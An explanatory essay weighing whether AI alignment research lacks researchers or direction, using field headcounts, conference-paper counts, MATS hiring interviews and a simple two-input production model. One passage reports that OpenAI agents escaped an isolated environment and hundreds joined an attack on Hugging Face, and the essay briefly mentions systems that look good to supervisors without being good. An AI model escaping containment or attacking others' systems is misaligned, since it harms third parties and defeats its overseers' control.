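# Is AI alignment limited by talent or by the difficulty of directing it?

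## What would it mean for alignment to be short of talent, or short of direction?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers security, governance and testing what AI systems can do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that this wider field is still small, with about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The figures are rough because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. The technical total also includes groups that work on AI security or forecasting, so by this count fewer than 600 people work on alignment itself.

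People who want alignment solved disagree about what holds it back. Some say the field needs many more researchers. Others say it lacks people who can lead research, or that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to use extra labour well. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input for which one more unit would raise output most, given the current amounts of the other inputs. An input can be essential without being the bottleneck. Alignment experiments require computers, for example, but a team with idle machines and nobody to program them gains nothing from another machine. If the team hires three programmers, computers may become the bottleneck.

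Economists use high pay as a rough test for this kind of scarcity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back a whole process "weak links" and observes that they are the source of scarcity "and hence earn high returns". Pay is a weaker clue in alignment than in most fields because no customer buys a solved alignment problem, and a researcher's salary partly reflects what they could earn by making AI systems more capable.

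A junior researcher and an experienced research lead (a person who can set an agenda and supervise others in carrying it out) differ in cost and in how long they take to train. So a funder deciding between them has to compare what the same amount of money or time would add if spent on each.

A bottleneck can move quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 post from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first claim that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They then describe AI agents that propose and run experiments by themselves, and conclude that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations, the tests that show whether an idea worked. The two claims are consistent, because once research labour is plentiful, something else limits progress.

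### Three tasks that go by the name of direction

"Direction" covers three tasks: choosing a problem, choosing an approach to it, and judging whether the result is any good. The experiment by Wen and colleagues separates these tasks. The researchers chose the problem, which was to train a strong AI model using only a weaker one's supervision, and they used an automatic score to judge the results. The agents were given loose starting suggestions but were free to choose their approach. Their success or failure is therefore evidence about choosing approaches. It doesn't show whether the same agents could have picked a worthwhile problem or recognised a good answer without a score.

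Critics who say that alignment lacks direction often have only one of these tasks in mind. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field fails in its choice of problems. He compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers, he says, choose easy problems over ones on which human survival might plausibly depend. Nate Soares has a related complaint. He thinks the hard part is that a system's alignment may stop holding when its capabilities suddenly grow, and that current research proposals neglect this problem. If either is right, the field could carry out all its current projects perfectly well and still fail.

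One reviewer of Wentworth's essay saw the same dispute as a disagreement about approach. According to the reviewer, Wentworth likes methods in the style of physics, while most alignment researchers prefer methods that build on present-day machine learning, and much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. The exchange doesn't settle who is right, because neither side can point to a solved version of the problem and check which work led to it.

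Others worry about judging results. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes practising alignment on AI systems that already beat people at some narrow task. A commenter on the proposal argued that the big problem is that people can't reliably evaluate outcomes. On this view, the likely failure is a system that looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Anthropic also described measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging" in an August 2026 report on automated research.

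The two problems need different remedies. If researchers are working on the wrong problems, a better way of scoring their results will not help much; somebody has to persuade them or their funders to choose different ones. If nobody can judge results, even the leaders of a well-chosen agenda cannot tell when to abandon it. The tasks also affect each other, since a group that misreads its last result will probably choose its next problem badly.

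Talent and direction overlap, because much direction comes from people with research taste, meaning skill at guessing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. A field with many capable experimenters but few people with taste could fairly be called short of both talent and direction. But hiring cannot quickly fix gaps in understanding that even the best people in the field have.

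### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How much direction a piece of work needs depends on how easily someone can check it. The standard terms for this come from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI and now at Anthropic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds on them.

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is writing code that has to run. In alignment, Wen and colleagues gave their agents the crisp task of raising a score called "performance gap recovered". This is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that a training method closes. A computer calculates the score, which leaves no room for dispute about the result.

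A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they used. In alignment, it is often similarly easy to tell from a record of a current model's actions whether it tried to deceive its user, even without a precise rule. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways.

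A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Comparing several reviewers' verdicts would expose many of their mistakes if those were unrelated, but it helps little when the reviewers share a blind spot. One example in alignment is deciding what a model's good results on honesty tests imply about how it will behave once it has the power to do serious harm. Researchers cannot safely test this directly, so they have to use substitutes and judge how much these show about the real case.

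A single project can include both crisp and fuzzy work. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, looks crisp when the outcome is a count of successful attacks, but somebody still had to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the model's actions.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, describes two sources of fuzziness in a task. The goal may be unclear, which makes it difficult to choose the problem, or the goal may be clear but its achievement hard to check, which makes it difficult to judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, since it includes deciding whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. This is one reason they doubt that handing alignment research to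 AI agents would be safe.

### An illustration with two inputs

A small model shows why the amount of one input can matter so much for the value of another. It is an illustration and not an estimate. Let L stand for labour, the work of carrying research out, and D for direction, all three tasks together. Both start at 1, and output Y is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2LD / (L + D)

One way to picture the formula is to imagine a finding that takes one month of hands-on work, then one month of choosing and judging. Ten times the labour cuts the hands-on work to a tenth of a month, so the finding takes 1.1 months instead of 2, and output rises to 1.82 times its original level (2 / 1.1). With unlimited labour, the hands-on work takes no time, but the month of choosing and judging remains, so output can never exceed twice its original level.

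At the start, neither input is a bottleneck, since doubling either labour (L) or direction (D) gives the same output of 1.33. After labour has grown tenfold, doubling it from 10 to 20 raises output only from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling direction instead raises output to 3.33. Labour is still as necessary as before, but more of it now adds little output.

This behaviour depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of one half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same family of formulas to study automation in the American economy. With two tasks and an elasticity of one half, their basic expression equals the harmonic mean apart from a constant factor. They point out that when the elasticity is below one, total output stays finite even if some inputs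 are infinite. Above one, output has no such limit. In the table, D stays at 1, the two inputs have equal weight and only the elasticity varies.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.50 | no limit |

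So two people may agree about how much labour and direction the field has today, and disagree only about the elasticity, even if one expects great things from extra labour and the other expects almost nothing.

For crisp tasks, there is some reason to think that labour can substitute well for direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for a lack of taste, because agents could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. This works when a score identifies the successful attempts. On a hard-to-supervise task, someone has to judge the result of every attempt, so labour is a poor substitute for direction. Jones makes a similar point about computers in general. We each have about 100 million times more transistors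 than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide "what hypothesis to test".

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that ten times the researchers provide ten times the labour, although added researchers may duplicate one another's work. It holds D fixed while L grows, although some of today's junior researchers will be leading projects in five years. Its elasticity was chosen for convenience. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in the wider economy, but that estimate isn't evidence about labour and direction in alignment research.

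### Four answers

Four answers to the question of what alignment lacks are in circulation, and each corresponds to a different claim about L and D.

If alignment is short of talent, the field has good problems but too few researchers to work on them. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the field has been saying this publicly for at least a year. In the model, L is small relative to D.

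There are too few leads. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in building the field come from "amplifiers", people who make a research team more productive by managing and supporting it. D is small, but recruitment and training can raise it.

The field understands too little. Wentworth thinks most researchers have no way to start on the core of the problem, so adding more people like them produces more work on the wrong things. D is small, and ordinary hiring does not raise it.

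In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, set out a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. This AI labour would end the talent shortage by making L enormous, but the size of the gain depends on whether AI systems can supply D as well. If they cannot, and the elasticity is one half, the total gain is only a doubling.

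Talent and direction are competing answers only if the whole field of alignment has the same shortage, and the hiring evidence suggests that it does not. When MATS interviewed employers for a 2024 report, their needs varied with the type of organisation. Safety teams at the large AI companies ranked "iterators", strong experimenters who advance an existing line of research, above "amplifiers", who are strongest as managers. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Those with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators more than machine learning engineers, and in independent research iterators ranked above "connectors", who start new lines of work. A large laboratory can therefore be short of experimenters while a growing non-profit is short of managers. Employers can also report only the vacancies they know how to describe, so these interviews would not reveal whether the whole field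 was working on the wrong problem.

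## What is the case that alignment needs more researchers?

The simplest argument for more alignment researchers is that there are very few of them. In 2022, AI safety had about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 non-technical ones. By 2025 it had roughly 600 and 500, and the number of research papers on the subject had grown even faster. Several years of growth now make it possible to check the claim that more people would bring more progress.

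### Counting the people

The same author made both headcounts, the first in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and the second in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The 2025 list has 67 active technical organisations with 604 workers. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, with 31. Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604, so on these figures new groups account for most of the growth since 2022.

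The fivefold rise in non-technical work is less certain. Organisations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 of the 489 people in the 2025 table, nearly three times the total estimated for 2022. Some of them have grown, but part of the rise probably comes from counting more generously. For instance, the 2025 table lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whereas a commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* proposed an estimate of 5, because many of the 21 fellows they found there worked at other organisations.

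The technical count is more likely to be too low than too high. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated staff at the big AI companies partly from their published research, which leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, while the table lists 30. In the EA Forum discussion of the analysis, its author also acknowledged not having heard of several organisations that a reader named. Universities are another gap. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a 2024 exchange, the same author suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true total could be much higher.

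Another reader noticed that the 2025 analysis had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers. The author said the revisions came partly from a longer list of organisations, which supports the reader's inference, and partly from a change of method, which doesn't. The 2022 model started each organisation with one person and added people steadily, while the 2025 model gives each organisation its present size from its founding.

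The newer assumption inflates the figures for the early years, making growth look slower than it was. The author's fitted curve rises by 21 per cent a year, but going from 300 to 600 in three years requires 26 per cent a year. Even that may be slower than the growth in researchers who make AI systems more capable, which one reader put at 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that estimate is right, safety researchers have become a smaller share of the people working on AI.

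### Counting the papers

More recent evidence comes from an open dataset of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

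| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The classification can be wrong because an abstract can present routine work in the language of safety, and its creators concede that the line between safety and related topics such as fairness is unclear. They published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. The dataset also leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which contain a large part of safety research.

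Between 2022 and 2025 the technical headcount doubled while the number of safety papers published rose more than fifteenfold. Most of the new papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, so the gap doesn't mean that safety researchers became nearly eight times as productive. The makers could obtain the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 of these had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the makers' list, compared with five of nine in 2019. They estimate that their search missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change this conclusion.

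Alignment and its neighbouring subjects have already drawn in a lot of labour that barely shows up in the headcounts. The dataset's makers think improving the quality and relevance of what interested researchers already do would be better than only adding papers and people.

### The argument from scale

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that too few people were working on alignment. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers overall. At the time, OpenAI had about 400 staff, seven of whom were on its scalable alignment team, which looks for methods that would still work on systems too capable for people to supervise.

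He also rejected the view that alignment is hopeless, arguing that the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence about how hard it is, because the same amount of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He regarded alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers could study with experiments. He called for billion-dollar projects, on the scale of the American covid vaccine programme, that would bring in the best people in machine learning.

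That inference was reasonable for a field of 300 people, but it weakens as the field grows. In 2022 about one accepted conference paper in 104 was on safety, and in 2026 it was one in 12. If the hard part of alignment stays unsolved while effort multiplies, lack of effort becomes a poorer explanation. Aschenbrenner could reply that little of the new work addresses the hard part. He already had that complaint in 2023, when he reviewed the main research programmes and found most of them either too far removed from real AI systems or likely to fail on systems smarter than people. So he wanted a change of direction as well as more researchers, and tripling the staff of the programmes he criticised would not have provided that.

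It is hard to say how many people would be enough. A participant in the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* said that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The same person gave two extremes, the Apollo programme with 400,000 workers and the law of gravitation with only Isaac Newton. Another participant replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

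These comparisons are useful only to the extent that alignment resembles the earlier problems. The genome project could divide its work among about 20 centres because everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like, but Newton's problem could not be split up that way. People who disagree about how many researchers alignment needs often disagree about which of the two it more closely resembles.

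### Projects waiting for people

Researchers inside the AI companies make a more direct case. Wen and colleagues say they have far more exciting directions than people, so time spent on well-specified problems is time not spent on vaguer, riskier ideas, where human judgement is needed most. If they are right, extra labour is valuable even if good judgement is rare, because it frees the people who have that judgement to work on those ideas. Wen and colleagues wanted to get the labour from AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to human recruits, provided that supervising them takes less time than they save.

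Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions requiring research taste take up "only a very small fraction" of his Anthropic team's time. He expects that automating the engineering would let the team get far more done, even if AI systems never learn to make those decisions well.

If he is right, the value of extra labour could be much greater than the earlier illustration with two inputs suggested. That illustration assumed that a finding takes equal amounts of hands-on work and direction. Now let s be the share of the time that goes on direction. With L for labour and D for direction, output becomes:

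Y = 1 / (s/D + (1 − s)/L)

When s is one half, this is the harmonic mean again. The table keeps D at 1 and varies s.

| Share of time spent on direction | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.90 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.17 | 100 |

Leike gives no figure, so the rows are only examples. But at 5 per cent, ten times the labour would produce almost seven times as many findings, even if nobody's taste improved.

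The time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance, though. A team may choose a project in an afternoon and work on it for a year, and if it chose badly, most of the year is wasted. The formula counts findings as if all were equally valuable. Leike is also describing one team with an established programme, and someone starting a new line of work would probably spend a larger share of their time deciding what to do. He also limits the claim to the present, when researchers can still read and understand what models produce, and he expects many current methods to work less well once they can't.

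The same essay reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This suggests they were short of finished work and would choose between staff and software according to which produced more of it.

### Effort, risk and unfilled jobs

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, makes the broader claim that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. This means that a given percentage increase in effort would bring a large percentage fall in risk, which is a different elasticity from the one between labour and direction. He thinks heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination could bring existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7 per cent.

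If so, the world is far from the point where trying harder stops helping. But Greenblatt's "trying" includes diplomacy and spending as well as research, so governments could lower the risk in his sense without hiring any alignment researchers. His remarks to Transformer on scalable oversight are more relevant. Scalable oversight is research on helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with the help of weaker AI. Greenblatt said that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he'd hoped. If researchers were scarce, we would expect to find promising areas like this one with too little work going into them.

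Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because recent progress had convinced him there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research. He believes current strategies will be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts a serious failure in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This doesn't refute Garriga-Alonso, who expected failures, but learning from them requires people to investigate them.

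METR, which investigated the attack alongside Redwood Research, is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, puts METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. Barnes would like the team to be many times larger, but it has grown little from the 31 recorded in the 2025 headcount. METR mostly evaluates AI systems rather than aligning them, but alignment teams offer similar salaries. 세계일보's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a South Korean newspaper report, describes an Anthropic advertisement for alignment researchers at $350,000 to $500,000. It also cites LinkedIn's finding that demand for AI safety staff, including policy and product staff, rose 91 per cent in a year.

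These employers have enough applicants overall. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety this year, about twice the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. If organisations still can't fill their posts, they must want something most newcomers don't yet have.

In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez asks listeners to the 80,000 Hours careers podcast to move into AI safety at once, because most of the work is "badly understaffed" and funding is available for good projects. Only part of her appeal concerns research. She passes on advice from Claire Zabel of the funder Coefficient Giving that most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move fast, or do safety research that can produce useful results quickly.

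Zabel's arithmetic explains the urgency. If there is only a year left and changing careers takes three months, a new recruit has nine useful months, and waiting one month loses more than a tenth of them. But someone who needs two years to become a productive alignment researcher would arrive too late, so the less time there is, the more the case for recruitment depends on people who can contribute almost immediately.

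### What a full list of projects shows

Nearly every research group has more ideas than staff to pursue them, even groups whose ideas are poor. A long list of unstaffed projects is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of researchers. Comparing the quality of the next project on the list with that of projects already under way is more informative.

Suppose a laboratory's ten researchers each take one of its ten best projects, and the laboratory then hires ten more people. If the next ten projects are as good as the first ten, the value of the laboratory's work doubles. If each project is worth half as much as the one ranked above it, the new researchers add only about 0.1%. In both cases, the laboratory could truthfully have said before hiring that it had more projects than people.

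Wen and colleagues call their waiting projects exciting, and they are well placed to know, but they make the claim at the start of a post that goes on to present a remedy for the shortage. They don't rank these projects or compare them with the work they already do.

A long list of excellent projects might still omit the one that matters. If Wentworth is right that researchers choose tractable problems over important ones, the same habit will have shaped the list, so their enthusiasm for those projects isn't evidence against his claim. More staff would finish the listed projects faster but wouldn't add the missing one.

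### What the growth has produced

The best evidence would be a record of what the extra people have achieved. Leike reports that misbehaviour in Anthropic's models fell sharply over six months of 2025, by the company's own automated tests, and that much of the drop came from simple changes to training. But his team also spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight research for hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They aren't sure why. Their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had correct answers, so their techniques had nothing to improve. People were already working on this problem, but they lacked an explanation of why their methods had failed. Still, one team's work over part of a year is limited evidence, and more people might have tried more explanations.

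The wider problem of alignment also remains unsolved. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Akshita Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes him alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment sufficiently. Both companies have hired alignment researchers for years.

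None of this shows how much adding researchers helped. Some of the improvement in current models might have happened without them. Garriga-Alonso credits training on human writing with giving models a fairly good understanding of human values, and developers adopted that method to make models capable. The lack of a plan for superintelligence also doesn't show that the extra researchers were useless, since they may have done work that a plan will depend on.

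Paper counts can't settle the matter either. Scoring each paper in the conference dataset for its relevance to existential risk proved difficult, because language models do this badly and human judgements sometimes contradict each other. Raw totals can be very misleading. The dataset has 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study. Yet Transformer credits model organisms research with many of the early demonstrations of misalignment. Much of that work presumably appeared in places the dataset doesn't cover.

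It would be more informative to take the methods that developers now use to keep their models honest and under control, and count how many of the people who devised them had joined the field since 2022.

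## Are the scarce people those who can lead research?

Thousands of people are finishing research fellowships in AI safety, yet employers with money still have unfilled posts. One explanation is that employers need people who can set an agenda and supervise others, while fellowships mostly produce people who need supervision. Kidd (2023), MATS's co-executive director, made an early version of this argument in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a strategy memo dated 7 May 2023. Kidd claimed that the field should pursue more lines of research at once, and that a shortage of good research leads was the main obstacle.

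### Why leads might be the limit

Kidd wanted many lines of research partly because, if powerful AI arrives soon, the existing teams won't have time to try one approach after another. A mix of approaches that would fail for unrelated reasons also protects the field against a single mistake. Each line of research needs somebody to decide what danger it addresses and how the results would help. Kidd thought this was especially hard in alignment, where there are few clear signs that work is on track and a new kind of AI system can disrupt a research agenda.

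People who carry out experiments seemed to him much easier to find. Ordinary machine-learning tutors can teach them, so their courses can grow without taking up alignment researchers' time. More experimenters would speed up an existing line of research, while another lead would let a new one start.

He gave three pieces of evidence. Redwood Research had shrunk, partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. Few alignment organisations had appeared despite great interest in the subject. And when one researcher joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment non-profit, the institute immediately hired five more people despite a long hiring freeze.

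Some of this evidence is now out of date, as many new organisations have formed since 2023 and big teams have grown. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He also described managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one on the Anthropic team with 18. He said that teams like these consider whether an applicant is worth the extra management and can soon take on some of it themselves. So a rich company can keep growing despite a shortage of leads by giving each manager more people, though each researcher probably gets less attention.

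### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In early 2024, MATS set out to test the claim about leads. For the study, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They sorted researchers into connectors, iterators and amplifiers.

Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, start new lines of work by linking theories about AI risk to experiments that are possible today. Iterators carry existing lines forward, and amplifiers are managers who understand the research well enough to take part in it. Any of the three can be a research lead, since a connector creates a new agenda, an experienced iterator can run a team within an existing one, and an amplifier can take over much of the supervision.

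The interviews help explain why employers ranked the types differently. The big AI companies wanted experienced iterators because they had a backlog of experiments to run and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's idea and had little use for a second connector. They began to need amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Universities also asked mainly for iterators, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

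According to yams and colleagues, the claim that leadership was the field's main bottleneck was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas. Several growing organisations said that candidates with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These organisations preferred good managers because their existing leaders could supply the vision.

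Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. But which type is the bottleneck depends on how much one more person of that type would add. In the discussion of the study, a co-author estimated that a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. That would make one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided that the organisation couldn't have taken on those people otherwise. An employer can therefore want five times as many iterators as managers and still gain more from one more manager than from one more iterator.

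A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said in the same discussion that the team considered manager its most important open role and expected management capacity to limit its growth. The team had struggled to find anyone with research or engineering experience who was also good at managing people and enthusiastic about its agenda.

### How demand had changed by late 2025

MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report, which summarizes his impressions and gives no statistics. He covered both technical work and governance, but held fewer interviews about governance.

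| Type | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | What employers expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Little demand, except for people with a strong record | AI companies wanted iterators with some of a connector's skills | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Iterators | Wanted by most organisations | Still the strongest preference in technical research | Less demand for juniors who only carry out experiments, within two to five years |
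| Amplifiers | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance | More demand for skill with people |

Employers expected these changes largely because AI agents were taking over routine experimental work. The two studies are only loosely comparable, since MATS interviewed a different mix of people and didn't check how well its 2024 findings had held up. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable, while Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two. Either forecast is bad for juniors who can only follow instructions, but a programme that trains managers would be quite different from one that trains people to invent agendas.

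Teichman's interviews also help explain why posts stay empty when there are plenty of applicants. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so organisations look for people who can work alone from the start, even when they have the money to hire others. They rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, because a bad hire would take up supervision time they can't spare. At some large organisations, though, senior staff had time for more people, but internal headcount limits prevented hiring.

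### Which kind of supervision is scarce

Junior places are highly competitive. MATS (2026) reported about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in its summer programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), which reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Zurek agrees with MATS that the field attracts plenty of young researchers but has too few senior ones to mentor them. Yet many fellowships leave places unfilled, which suggests that a lack of mentors isn't always what keeps applicants out.

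The figures for mentors support the same conclusion. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to mentor in a summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80 per cent of them. He said that at least 100 and perhaps 150 of those rejected were good enough, and that he passes their names to other programmes. MATS has also set its cut-offs for mentors partly by how many fellows it wanted, which was 80 in one round. But Kidd also said on the podcast that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety.

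Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of 1.25. At those rates, the number of would-be mentors per working researcher doubles in about four years. Kidd himself concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints.

These statements may be compatible, because guiding a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. A researcher may have time for a fellow but not for an employee. If so, more fellowships would put idle mentors to use but would also send more juniors to employers who cannot supervise them.

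Research managers can make existing supervision go further. At MATS they help fellows plan their work, stay productive and communicate with their mentors. Fellows estimated that this help let them get 18 per cent more done. A research manager with about six fellows would therefore add about as much output as one extra fellow. Daniel Filan, who made this calculation in a recruitment post for MATS, thought it plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value. Zurek adds that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, so the field can recruit them from a wider pool.

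Evidence about people who run whole organisations is thinner. Zurek suspects that the field has too few leaders but found only anecdotes to support this, and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. A shortage of leaders could be hard to see from outside, because when an organisation cannot find a new leader, one of its researchers may take the job out of duty. That fills the vacancy but leaves the organisation with one fewer researcher, and the new leader may be a poor manager.

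### Agendas that nobody advertises for

A reader of the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A founder with an agenda has little reason to hire someone to pursue a rival one, and a person with a good new agenda may prefer to start an organisation. Employers would therefore show little interest in connectors whether the field had enough agendas or far too few. The study's researchers said they had deliberately given little attention to the needs of new organisations. Teichman made a similar distinction in 2025, reporting that employers mostly asked for iterators but that training people to set agendas might do more for the field as a whole.

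On the podcast Into AI Safety, host Jacob Haimes passed on a friend's complaint that the field was training paralegals when it lacked lawyers. Kidd answered that iterators do more than assist. He had been one himself as a physicist, forming and testing new hypotheses within established theories. He also said that people who run laboratories tell him they have more ideas than they can pursue. He asked how critics who consider all the current ideas hopeless would recognise a good one.

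His answer deals well with the claim that iterators are only assistants, but it is less convincing about missing agendas, because anyone who runs a laboratory already has an agenda they believe in. Still, the 2024 interviews give some reason to doubt that the field lacks people who want to be connectors. Many would-be connectors had applied to MATS and similar programmes, and one interviewee complained that plenty of "idea guys" had no very good ideas. The shortage, if there is one, is of good agendas, and recruiting more people who hope to write them may not help much.

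MATS also has an interest in the answer, since funders have good reason to support a mentorship programme if the field is short of mentored researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd declared a conflict of interest. The agreement between sources is weaker than it looks because Zurek's review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, as Zurek acknowledges.

MATS's less convenient findings therefore deserve extra weight. Kidd scoped and edited the 2024 study, which supported only part of the claim in his own memo. In 2025, employers said three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead, which would produce less research but let employers assess four to five times as many candidates.

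### How leads are made

According to yams and colleagues, someone with a strong technical background may need six months or more of training to become a useful iterator in AI safety. Some iterators develop the taste to lead a team after running enough experiments, but others never do. Amplifiers mostly learn to manage in ordinary jobs, often outside AI safety. Connectors take the longest to train because they learn by arguing with experienced researchers over a long period, and they may produce little in the meantime. The shortage partly perpetuates itself because the people best able to train connectors have the least time.

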